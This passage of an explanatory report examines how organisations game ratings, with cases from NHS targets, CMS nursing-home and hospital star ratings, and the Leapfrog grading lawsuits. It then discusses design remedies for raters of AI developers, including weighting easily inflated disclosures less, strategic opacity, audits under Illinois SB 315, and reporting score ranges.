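They worried that targets turn honest triers into gamers. An honest manager who reports 70% may lose a job to one who falsely reports 75%, and other managers will learn to misreport too.

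Gaming was clearly not negligible, since between 7% and 33% of organisations did it in the studies that Bevan and Hood cite. The lower figure comes from waiting-list checks and the higher one from ambulance records, so the range covers different kinds of gaming and isn't an estimate for the NHS as a whole. Their claim that the star ratings made gaming more common has less support, because they had no comparable figures from before 2001 and some trusts were already altering waiting lists by then.

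Better figures did not exist because nobody systematically audited the data, most of which came from the trusts themselves. Bevan and Hood called this the "audit hole" and suspected that the government preferred not to look, since it also wanted to report success. They recommended independent audits, random checks and less predictable monitoring. Without such checks, the government couldn't tell whether a trust that reported meeting its targets had improved everywhere, neglected whatever the targets left out, met them in a way that defeated their purpose, or made up the figures.

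Finding the gaming did not necessarily stop it. In 2006, after whistleblowers came forward, an audit found that six of England's 31 ambulance trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Wiltshire's ambulance service had been among the worst offenders in the inspectorate's original analysis. Bevan and Hamblin report that its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after that analysis and after at least two changes of leadership.

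## Star ratings of American hospitals and nursing homes

The United States government rates nursing homes and hospitals from one to five stars. The nursing home ratings began in 2008 and relied heavily on figures the homes reported about themselves. In 2018 the government replaced the self-reported staffing figures with payroll records but left most of the other self-reported data in place, so outsiders can see what effect the better records had.

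The rater is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older and low-income Americans.

### How a nursing home earned five stars

CMS starts with inspections, which take place about once a year. Inspectors' findings give each home one to five stars relative to other homes in its state, and only the top 10% in a state can get five. CMS then adds or subtracts stars for staffing and for a set of quality measures, such as how many residents had a serious fall. Homes originally supplied the data for both of these parts, so a home with a middling inspection could reach the top rating on its own figures:

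3 (inspection) + 1 (staffing) + 1 (quality measures) = 5 stars

Higher star ratings were valuable to nursing homes. Brookings (2016) cites an estimate that one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after CMS released the ratings, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

In *Winning at All Costs* (2018), Han, Yaraghi and Gopal looked for inflated figures at 1,219 California nursing homes between 2009 and 2013. They combined the ratings with the homes' financial accounts and with complaints made to the state. Homes with more to gain financially reported better figures. But according to a summary one of the researchers wrote for Brookings, homes with good self-reported scores did not tend to have good inspection results in the same year or the next. Inspection results predicted patients' complaints, but the overall rating did not.

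To estimate how many homes were inflating their figures, the researchers first picked out homes that showed no sign of it. According to NIHCM, a health care research foundation, they fitted a model to those homes and used it to predict the highest rating that each of the others could plausibly have earned. They counted any home rated higher than that as a likely inflator. The published study put the share at 6 to 8.5%, according to Chief Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine. The 2016 working paper had put it at about 6 to 12%.

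This estimate could be too high or too low. It would count a home as an inflator if the home was better than the model predicted, and it would miss a home that exaggerated only slightly. Inspections and self-reports also cover partly different things, since a home can have plenty of nurses and an unsafe kitchen.

*The New York Times* reached a harsher conclusion in March 2021, after analysing payroll records and 373,000 inspection reports nationwide. It found that homes with five stars for quality of care were nearly as likely to fail an inspection as to do very well in one. It also reported that homes left out accidents and understated their use of dangerous drugs, and that CMS rarely audited the data.

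### From self-reports to payroll records

CMS used to calculate staffing stars from the staffing that nursing homes reported for a short period around the annual inspection. Since 2018, it has used the Payroll-Based Journal, which records the hours staff work every day of the year.

Geng, Grabowski and Stevenson (2019) examined these payroll records in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*. The records covered 15,399 homes from April 2017 to March 2018, according to the trade publication McKnight's, and 70% of the homes had reported more staff under the old system than their payroll showed. The gap was largest at for-profit homes. Lagasse, in *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, reported that more than half of all homes reached the staffing level CMS expected on fewer than 20% of days. Staffing was also low at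 weekends.

Exaggeration can explain only part of the gap. Grabowski told VUMC (2019), the news service of Vanderbilt's medical centre, that staffing had also been abnormally high around inspections. Suppose a home normally provides 3.0 hours of nursing per resident per day but raises this to 3.8 for the two weeks around its inspection. The old form would show 3.8, and every hour on it would be real. The payroll average for the year would be

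(50 × 3.0 + 2 × 3.8) / 52 = 3.03 hours

Covering a longer period would therefore remove nearly all of the benefit, even if nobody had lied. English hospitals had used the same tactic when the government measured their emergency departments for a single week.

In July 2018, Kaiser Health News reported that CMS had lowered the staffing rating of almost 1,400 nursing homes, about one in 11, to one star because their payroll records showed too many days without a registered nurse or because they had failed to supply usable records. Care at these homes had not necessarily worsened that year.

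The switch is a natural experiment without a comparison group, because every home changed systems at about the same time. It is good evidence that the old figures were too high, but much weaker evidence about whether homes then hired more nurses, because the old and new figures cover different parts of the year.

Some gaming remained possible. Homes still had more staff around inspections, which barely affects a yearly average but may impress the inspectors, whose findings count most toward the rating. A yearly average can also hide low staffing on weekends, and CMS did not include weekend staffing in the rating until 2022. The inspector general's office at the federal health department (HHS OIG) still describes the payroll data as self-reported, because the homes submit it.

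### Falls that homes did not report

Payroll records did not improve the quality measures, many of which come from homes' own assessments of their residents. Homes must record any fall that causes a major injury. Hospital bills provide an independent check on these records, because a resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared the two sources for the year beginning July 2022. It found 42,236 falls that put a resident in the hospital with a major injury. Nursing homes had not reported 18,369 of them.

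| Group | Share of falls not reported |
|---|---|
| Homes with a published fall rate of 0–2% | Almost two thirds |
| Homes with a published fall rate of 5% or more | About one third |
| Homes with five stars | 45% |
| Homes with one star | 43% |
| Residents staying up to 100 days | 54% |
| Residents staying longer | 27% |

One five-star home in New York had 13 such falls and reported three. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, well below the national average of 3.4%.

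HHS OIG did not determine why homes left falls out. The link between unreported falls and low published rates doesn't prove gaming, since leaving falls out lowers a home's rate whatever the reason. The figures for long and short stays suggest that stars were not the main reason. Only falls among long-stay residents count toward the star rating, yet homes reported these more reliably than other falls, the opposite of what we would expect if they were mainly protecting their stars. Poor record-keeping may explain much of the problem, though a family choosing a home by its fall rate would be misled either way.

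### Diagnoses that removed residents from the count

The evidence of intent is much clearer for another quality measure, the share of long-stay residents who take antipsychotic drugs. These drugs can sedate people, and they increase the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia. But they are a standard treatment for schizophrenia, so CMS leaves residents with that diagnosis out of the measure.

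Suppose 30 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, a rate of 30%. Staff then add a schizophrenia diagnosis to the records of 20 of them. CMS excludes those 20 and counts 10 of the remaining 80 residents, so the rate falls to 12.5%, although everyone is still taking the same drugs.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) quotes interviews in which staff admitted to giving residents inappropriate schizophrenia diagnoses. One director of nursing said everyone knew that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". At one home, the reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from over 80% to 5% within a few years. If actual use there had stayed at 80%, the home would have had to diagnose schizophrenia in about 79 of every 80 residents taking the drugs.

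Some homes had a system for it:

- Electronic records alerted nurses when a resident took an antipsychotic without having a schizophrenia diagnosis.
- Company officials told staff at two homes to use the diagnosis for residents with any of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and coma.
- Several homes sent CMS "corrections" that replaced accurate past records with false ones.

The false diagnoses also harmed residents. Some with dementia did not get suitable treatment for it, and staff sometimes attributed symptoms of infection to schizophrenia without testing for an infection.

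Some medical directors also added schizophrenia diagnoses to avoid questions from pharmacists and inspectors, who are supposed to challenge an antipsychotic prescription that has no suitable diagnosis. Removing the measure from the star rating would therefore leave this reason to falsify records.

The 40 inspections behind these findings date from 2018 to 2021, and HHS OIG chose them partly because inspectors had already found problems. They therefore do not show national trends, as HHS OIG says and as the American Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes, told the press, HealthDay reports. But national data point the same way. In 2021, HHS OIG found that nearly a third of the residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claim for it. The number of these unsupported cases rose by 194% between 2015 and 2019, according to a later HHS OIG report quoted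 in a letter by Senator Charles Grassley (2023). A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, because doctors don't always bill for a condition, but gaps in billing alone would not explain such a steep rise.

For years, the measure may have made antipsychotic use look lower than it was. *The New York Times* reported in September 2021 that at least 21% of nursing home residents were taking antipsychotics, while the official figure, which left out residents with schizophrenia, was under 15%. Acumen's *Refinement of the Nursing Home (NH) Antipsychotic Medication Measures TEP Summary Report* (2023) reports that an expert panel advising CMS saw data showing a slight fall in antipsychotic use and a significant rise in reported schizophrenia from 2012 to 2022.

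### Audits and a second source of data

CMS began routine audits of schizophrenia records in early 2023. When a home fails an audit, CMS cuts its quality rating to one star for six months, which lowers its overall rating by a star, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A home selected for an audit can skip it by admitting to the errors, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits*. The audits were designed to correct ratings more than to help individual patients. Officials said at the start that they had no immediate plans to intervene in patients' care or tell the families of people with false diagnoses, Fortune (2023) reported.

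In March 2026, fewer than 1% of about 15,000 homes had a quality rating affected by one of these audits or a related inspection, according to Connole in a trade digest. This figure doesn't measure how common false diagnoses are, because CMS audits only selected homes and a penalty that lasts six months drops out of later counts.

CMS also changed the measure in January 2026. It now checks the homes' reports against insurance claims, which can reveal unreported drugs and unsupported diagnoses. CMS expected this to raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98% (*Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare*, 2025) because it would count more of the drugs residents were already taking. CMS awards points on this measure by ranking homes into ten equal groups, so the correction changes how homes rank against one another without lowering everyone's score.

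At first, the check wrongly counted some residents with a real history of schizophrenia, which could have penalised homes that treated them properly. CMS corrected this in April and said the effect on ratings was not significant, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*.

HHS OIG recommends that CMS publish the results of its audits and look for suspicious patterns across homes with the same owner. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected these recommendations, and it points out that its own inspections uncovered the cases in the report. In June 2026, HHS OIG (2026) announced a nationwide analysis of antipsychotic use, which could show the scale of the problem better than 40 selected inspections.

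### The formula behind hospital stars

CMS has also given hospitals an overall star rating since 2016. The formula caused some hospitals' ratings to change sharply, even when their care had not changed as much.

The original formula sorted a hospital's results into seven groups, such as deaths, readmissions and safety, and scored each group with a latent variable model. For the safety group, the model assumed that each hospital has a hidden level of safety that affects all its safety measures. It estimated that level by giving the most weight to the measures that best tracked the pattern they shared. This works well if all the measures reflect the same thing, as a pupil's marks in algebra and geometry might. But infections and surgical complications can have quite different causes. If the measures are only weakly correlated, the model can give nearly all the weight to one of them.

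Rush University Medical Center in Chicago found that one of the eight safety measures accounted for about 98% of the safety score, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. Safety made up 22% of the overall rating, so this measure determined over a fifth of it. For the first four releases, the dominant measure was PSI-90, which combines several kinds of complication. It then switched to complications from hip and knee replacements. CMS derived the weights from the data rather than from a judgment about which measures mattered most, so the weights could change whenever the data did.

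A simplified example with two measures and invented scores shows what such a switch can do. An average hospital scores zero, and higher scores are better.

| | PSI-90 | Hip and knee | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, 98% of the weight on PSI-90 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.96 |
| Year 2, 98% of the weight on hip and knee | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.76 |

The hospital's score fell sharply even though it improved on both measures. With equal weights, its score would have risen from 0 to 0.2. Dan Adelman, a professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, explains in the school's *How to help fix the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* that under the real formula, too, a hospital's rating could fall even if it improved on every measure relative to all other hospitals.

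In 2018, CMS told Rush, which had five stars, that its next rating would be three, although the underlying data showed improvement in many areas. Rush took its analysis to CMS in May, and Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* links the University of Chicago Medicine, the Association of American Medical Colleges and the hospital services company Vizient to the analysis. Rush had an interest in the result and complained only after learning that it would lose stars, but its argument was about arithmetic that others could check.

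After an outcry from hospitals, CMS delayed the new ratings until February 2019 and modified them. Rush's three-star rating therefore appeared only in a preview, and the published ratings gave it four stars, according to Rush University's *Rush Hospitals Receive Four Stars*.

In 2021 CMS replaced the model with simple averages. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), it also merged three groups of measures into one, leaving five, and began comparing hospitals only with others that had results in the same number of groups. Hospitals can now see in advance how much each measure counts, and the weights no longer jump between releases. Equal weights are still arbitrary, because a poor indicator of safety counts as much as a good one. Predictable weights also make it easier for hospitals to work out which improvements will earn the most points.

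Raters' different formulas can also give the same hospital different results. In 2019, Johns Hopkins Hospital ranked third in the country in U.S. News, received a B from the Leapfrog Group and had three stars from CMS, even though the raters used mostly the same data, according to Chicago Booth.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Hospitals and surgeons can also improve a score by changing whom they treat. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can notice risks that the adjustment misses.

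Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and ten very sick ones, who each have a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of them will die. If the adjustment recognises only half of the extra danger and puts the sick patients' risk at 11%, it will predict 2.9 deaths:

90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.11 = 2.9

The surgeon then looks worse than expected despite doing a normal job on difficult cases. The surgeon could match the prediction exactly by turning those ten patients away, without operating any better.

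David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in a 2003 paper, *Is More Information Better?* They compared elderly Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania, before and after those states began publishing report cards, with patients in states without them. They looked at everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery. Turning away sick patients could improve the average for surgery patients but not for everyone who had a heart attack, because surgeons can't choose who has one.

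The researchers found that surgery shifted toward healthier patients. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other studies are more favourable. Eric Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationally, and found no sign that patients were having to leave the state for surgery. But we would also expect deaths among surgical patients to fall if surgeons avoided the sickest people, so this result is hard to interpret without evidence on those who didn't have surgery.

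In 2004, David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum posed a stronger challenge when they found that New York hospitals identified as having high death rates lost patients, particularly healthier ones, and then improved. Choosing easier patients can't readily explain the improvement, because these hospitals were losing healthier patients.

The disagreement is partly due to timing and method. Dranove and his colleagues had data only up to 1994, when report cards were new and surgeons may have overreacted to them. They measured illness before surgery mainly by earlier hospital use, a rough guide. Their result is good evidence that publishing death rates can push surgeons toward healthier patients, but it doesn't show that report cards always harm patients on balance.

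### Leapfrog and the hospitals that did not answer

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit, gives hospitals safety grades from A to F twice a year, using federal data and a voluntary survey. If a hospital doesn't complete the survey, Leapfrog has to decide how to treat the missing data.

Suppose federal data and the survey each make up half of a hospital's grade. One hospital scores 80 out of 100 on the federal data but doesn't answer the survey. Other hospitals average 70 on the survey.

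| Treatment of the missing half | Hospital's total |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 80 |
| Use other hospitals' average | 75 |
| Give the lowest possible score | 40 |

If a hospital declines a survey and the rater leaves the survey out of its score or fills in the average, the hospital can hide bad results. If the rater gives it the lowest score instead, declining no longer helps, but a safe hospital that declined is treated the same as a dangerous one. Declining can be a warning sign, as with the AI companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey, but a hospital might also decline because it dislikes the rater or doesn't want to spend staff time on a survey.

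Leapfrog gave the lowest scores on some measures to five Florida hospitals that had not taken part in its 2024 survey. The hospitals, part of the Tenet Healthcare chain, received D and F grades and sued Leapfrog in April 2025. Their leaders said the grades had kept patients away, according to Healthcare Dive.

After a five-day trial, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026. He found that the method "has no scientific basis" and broke Florida's consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals* reports that he ordered Leapfrog to remove the grades, stop using the method for these hospitals and notify its paying licensees of the ruling. Hospitals had tried and failed to suppress Leapfrog's grades in court in 2018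 and 2019, according to the Leapfrog Group.

The order covered only five hospitals, but Leapfrog left about 450 non-participants without a grade that spring. Withholding grades avoids calling a hospital dangerous when nobody knows whether it is, but it may also let a hospital that expects a bad grade escape one by not participating.

The judge refused to reconsider in June, and Leapfrog took the case to a federal appeals court. Its September brief argued that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment and that the hospitals had not proved it acted with malice, according to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026). Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports that large news organisations have supported Leapfrog's free-speech argument.

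Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a second case in November 2026, suing Leapfrog and its chief executive, Leah Binder, in a state court in Seminole County (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). The state alleges that Leapfrog gave hospitals the lowest scores without supporting data. It also says that Leapfrog told patients its ratings were peer-reviewed and backed by experts, which Uthmeier called "a lie" (Mayer, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog, says misleading hospital safety grades influenced patients' care*). The state still has to prove these allegations.

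Legal costs alone could threaten a small rater. The hospitals asked for $10.5 million in fees, but the judge has put the claim on hold until the appeals end. Leapfrog called it "a financial death sentence", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tenet system asks court to make Leapfrog pay $10.5M in legal fees*. *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* warned that the ruling puts ratings everywhere at risk, from Amazon to Moody's. This probably goes too far, because the dispute was about scores that Leapfrog assigned without data. A rater that gives the worst possible score when data is missing has more reason to worry than one that reports the data as missing.

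## How to design a rating that is harder to game

A rater can give less weight to evidence that is easy to inflate, keep some of its criteria secret, or check what companies tell it. It can also change how it presents scores and how it treats missing data. Each of these remedies has drawbacks, and most of the evidence for them comes from fields other than AI.

### Less weight on what is easy to inflate

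Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight to give evidence that people can inflate. In their model, a company has a true quality, *q*, which the rater wants to know, and a gaming ability, *g*, which covers anything that makes inflation cheaper or more attractive, such as a large policy team. The company sends the rater a signal of its quality. The more weight (*b*) the rater gives the signal, the more the company inflates it:

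signal = q + b·g

The rater multiplies the signal by *b* to get the score:

score = b·q + b²·g

In the simplest case, *q* and *g* are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average squared gap between a company's score and its true quality is then

error = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The (1 − b)² is the true quality that the score leaves out, and the b⁴ is the gaming that it lets in.

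| Weight on the signal | Quality left out | Gaming let in | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rater that takes the signal at face value is as wrong, on average, as one that ignores it and gives every company the same score. The best weight to give the signal is about 0.59.

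A rater that keeps adjusting to the latest data will end up giving the signal a weight of about 0.68. It starts with full weight, finds that the signal has become unreliable and lowers the weight. Companies then game less, the signal improves and the rater raises the weight again, until both the weight and the amount of gaming settle. To do better, the rater has to commit to a weight of 0.59. This is hard because at 0.59 companies game so little that the latest data would justify a weight of about 0.74.

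Reviewers for the AI Safety Index choose their weights after reading the evidence instead of committing to them in advance, so they will tend to give a convincing document as much weight as it seems to deserve.

The 0.59 figure doesn't apply to AI, because nobody has measured how much developers differ in gaming ability. If the signal were twice as easy to inflate, the best weight would be about 0.42 and the error 0.46. Frankel and Kartik conclude more generally that a rater should cut weights most where manipulation is easiest. Their example is a credit score, which should rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much credit they are using this month. An AI rater could similarly favour several years of published test results over a policy that appeared last week.

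By the earlier estimate, disclosures and commitments make up about 51% of the AI Safety Index. If the reviewers multiplied the weight of those indicators by 0.59 and kept the other weights the same, their share would fall to about 38%. Shrinking every indicator equally would achieve little, because the press reports the companies' ranking, which would not change.

Some experimental evidence supports this idea. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* describes an experiment that measured how hard it is for people to change the behaviour that a decision rule uses. Rules that accounted for this difficulty performed better in practice than rules that ignored it.

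The main drawback is that the rater discards information, including the policies of companies that mean what they write. The model also treats all gaming as waste. If writing a policy sometimes leads a company to follow it, a rater that wants to encourage this should give policies more weight than the formula suggests. The damage in the model comes from differences in developers' ability to game the rating. If every developer inflated its documents by the same amount, the scores would all be too high, but a rater could subtract the excess. AI developers probably differ a lot, since some have large policy teams and others have hardly any policy staff.

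### Keeping companies guessing

Students who don't know which questions will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service exams in 1830, and Bevan and Hood used it to argue for less predictable assessment of English hospitals.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when it helps to keep people uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In the model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier. If the employer announces how much each task pays, the worker concentrates on the easy one. The employer can instead announce two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both.

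A simplified version shows how this might apply to a scorecard. A developer has 10 units of effort, and the rater will toss a coin to decide whether to score documents or practice. Each unit spent on practice earns 1 point.

| Points per unit of documents | Division of effort | Score if documents count | Score if practice counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | All documents | 12 | 0 | 6 |
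| 1.2 | Even split | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | All documents | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | Even split | 15 | 5 | 10 |

When documents are only slightly cheaper, an even split lowers the developer's average score by half a point and removes the risk of a zero. When they cost a third as much, it lowers the average by five points, and many developers would rather take the risk. This agrees with Ederer and colleagues, who found that secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other. The employer must also care that both tasks get done, and the worker must strongly dislike risk. Otherwise, an open scheme does better, because workers want higher pay to put up with the uncertainty.

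Secrecy about what a rating will check is therefore a poor way to stop developers from writing policies instead of doing safety work, since writing costs so much less. It works better when the practices that might be checked cost about the same, such as when a rater chooses which of a company's security controls to inspect this year. Developers may also dislike risk enough for secrecy to work, if the Stanford team is right that large companies mostly want to avoid a low rank on its transparency index.

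An employer can also wait to see the results before deciding which task to reward more. In an earlier version of the paper, Ederer and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as choosing the task by coin toss, because a worker who neglects one task makes the employer more likely to reward that task. The AI Safety Index's reviewers have similar freedom, which is a weakness in Frankel and Kartik's model. Frankel and Kartik consider one piece of evidence that is easy to inflate, while Ederer and colleagues consider two kinds of useful work that the employer wants the worker to balance. A rater could fix a low weight for documents as a whole and leave open which practices it will examine.

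These results are theoretical, and no AI rater is known to have tested them. U.S. News said in 2010 that it would stop fully disclosing its law school ranking method, but no known study isolates the effect of that decision.

Secret criteria can also be unfair, because a company can't correct a mistake or challenge a criterion it doesn't know about. A rater that keeps its weights secret could favour a company without anyone noticing, which is a particular problem if the rater also campaigns on policy. Secrecy also makes a scorecard less useful to companies that want to improve, because they need to know what good practice looks like.

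A rater can avoid most of this by publishing the full list of criteria and keeping secret only which ones it will check closely, as a tax authority does with audits. After grading, it should publish which criteria it checked closely and why. Safety tests with private items already work in a similar way.

### Checking what companies say

False reporting pays if

gain from the false claim > chance of getting caught × penalty

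Suppose a developer gains $2 million from a false claim about its safety procedures. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is $50,000, so lying is profitable. An annual audit with an 80% chance of exposing the claim raises the expected penalty to $800,000, which is still too low. If the fine for a repeat offence is $3 million, the expected penalty for repeating the claim is $2.4 million, so the developer does better to stop.

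The chance of detection and the $2 million are invented. The fines come from a new Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the penalty, but a claim that helps a large developer release a model on time could be worth far more than $2 million.

A rater can punish false claims by deducting points, even though it can't fine anyone. Suppose a false claim earns 2 points, and each check has a 90% chance of exposing it. A company that gets caught loses those 2 points, plus more as a penalty.

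| Share of claims checked | Chance of getting caught | Extra penalty needed to make lying unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4.5% | 42 points |
| 1 in 5 | 18% | 9 points |
| Half | 45% | 2.4 points |
| All | 90% | 0.2 points |

A small non-profit might be able to check one claim in five and deduct 10 points for each false one. A penalty of 42 points would be hard to defend, because an honest mistake could ruin a company's score.

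Checks reduce cheating. In a field experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. But the audits didn't end corruption, and officials gave more project jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to object to.

It also matters who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes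 together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

A rater can sometimes avoid audits by using records that companies keep for another purpose, as CMS did when it switched to payroll data for nursing homes. Raters of AI developers have few equivalents so far. Bills for computing time might show how much testing a developer ran, but no rater can demand to see them.

### What auditors of AI companies can see

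In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when it enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From January 2028, large frontier developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal compliance controls.

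The auditor gets all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. According to the Future of Life Institute, the auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

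These rules leave some gaps.

- The developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this matters.
- DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.
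- The audit covers compliance with the act, which largely means whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass, much as vague wording lowers the risk of a fine under California's SB 53.

California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help a rater find out who carried out an audit and whether anyone had complained about the auditor, but it gives auditors no right to see anything inside a company.

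Some developers have also offered access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside frontier developers. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could watch a test as it runs or ask an engineer why a result is missing from a system card, while an annual auditor has to work from records. But each company can decide what its evaluators see and publish, and can withdraw the offer. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to criticise them.

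In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing, proposes four assurance levels to describe how thorough an audit is. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

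| Route | What the auditor can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | All material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | The public sees a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing new | It covers auditors' conduct, not their access |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly daily work and tests in progress | The company sets the terms |
| AVERI's levels | More at each level, up to continuous access | It is a proposal, so companies need not agree |

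A scorecard could use AVERI's scale by printing the level of checking next to each grade. A C verified by auditors might deserve more trust than a B based on the company's own documents. But giving auditors deep access costs money, and every outsider who can reach a developer's models or security plans creates another possible way for them to be stolen.

### Separate grades for disclosure and practice

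If a scorecard grades what a company publishes separately from what it does, the company can't make up for weak practice by publishing more. For example, if xAI earned a B in Information Sharing, its disclosure grade would improve but its practice grade wouldn't change.

A separate grade for practice is useful only if it doesn't depend on the same documents as the other grade. Many of the index's practice indicators rely on system cards, so moving them to another column would not make them harder to game. A strict rater would count a practice only if someone outside the company had confirmed it, and would have little to put in that column for most companies today. Readers may also average the two grades themselves, or look only at the better one.

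### Marking down weakened promises

SaferAI already lowers a company's score when the company weakens its framework, because the new text earns fewer points. A rater could also deduct extra points when the company gives no reason for the change. Google DeepMind would have lost these extra points for softening its promise to update its safety cases. Anthropic, which explained why it dropped its pledge to pause, would have lost only the points that the pledge had earned.

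The penalty for dropping a promise must not be so large that a company would do better never to make one. Anthropic's pledge was worth about 1.6 points on SaferAI's scale. If a company earns 1.6 points a year for three years and then loses an extra 1.6 points for one year, its total is still higher than if it had never made the promise. If the penalty lasted five years, its total would be lower.

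Companies could get around the rule by publishing a bland explanation, so the rater should require them to quote the old wording, give the reason for the change and describe any replacement. They could also weaken a promise a little at a time. Comparing each new version with the strongest one from the past three years would catch this, but it could also penalize companies for sensible corrections to promises they had made too hastily.

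### Rules for silence

In theory, companies should not be able to hide a low score by declining to disclose it. Suppose three companies have true scores of 30, 60 and 90, and readers assume that any silent company is average. The company with 90 will disclose its score because the average is only 60. The average of the other two is 45, so the company with 60 will disclose too. Readers can then infer that the company still silent has the lowest score.

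This fails if readers don't notice a developer's silence or don't think about why it is silent. A scorecard can help by making missing evidence obvious. But after the ruling against Leapfrog, it can't safely give missing items the lowest score, and leaving them out of the rating rewards developers for staying silent.

A better method is to show what the missing evidence could do to the score. Suppose a company scores 60 out of 100 on the evidence available, but a fifth of the evidence is missing. Its total must lie between

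0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48

and

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68

The rater can publish "48 to 68" without claiming to know anything about the missing part. A company that would do well on that part can narrow the range by answering. Weaker companies might still prefer the wide range, so the rater could announce in advance that no company can get a grade above C in a domain where most of the evidence is missing.

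The rule should also distinguish between a company that refused to answer and one to which the question doesn't apply. Some questions may not apply to developers of open models, for example. The rater has to decide which questions apply, because some companies would otherwise claim that the ones they don't want to answer don't apply to them.

### Ranges instead of ranks

Ranks reward companies for tiny differences in score. On the AI Safety Index, Z.ai finished one place above Alibaba Cloud with a lead of 0.01. The institute could show how uncertain the scores are by publishing how much its reviewers disagreed, without naming them. If the margin were 0.2 either way (the real one is unknown), the middle of the July 2026 table would look like this:

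| Company | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.12–1.52 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.68–1.08 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.67–1.07 |
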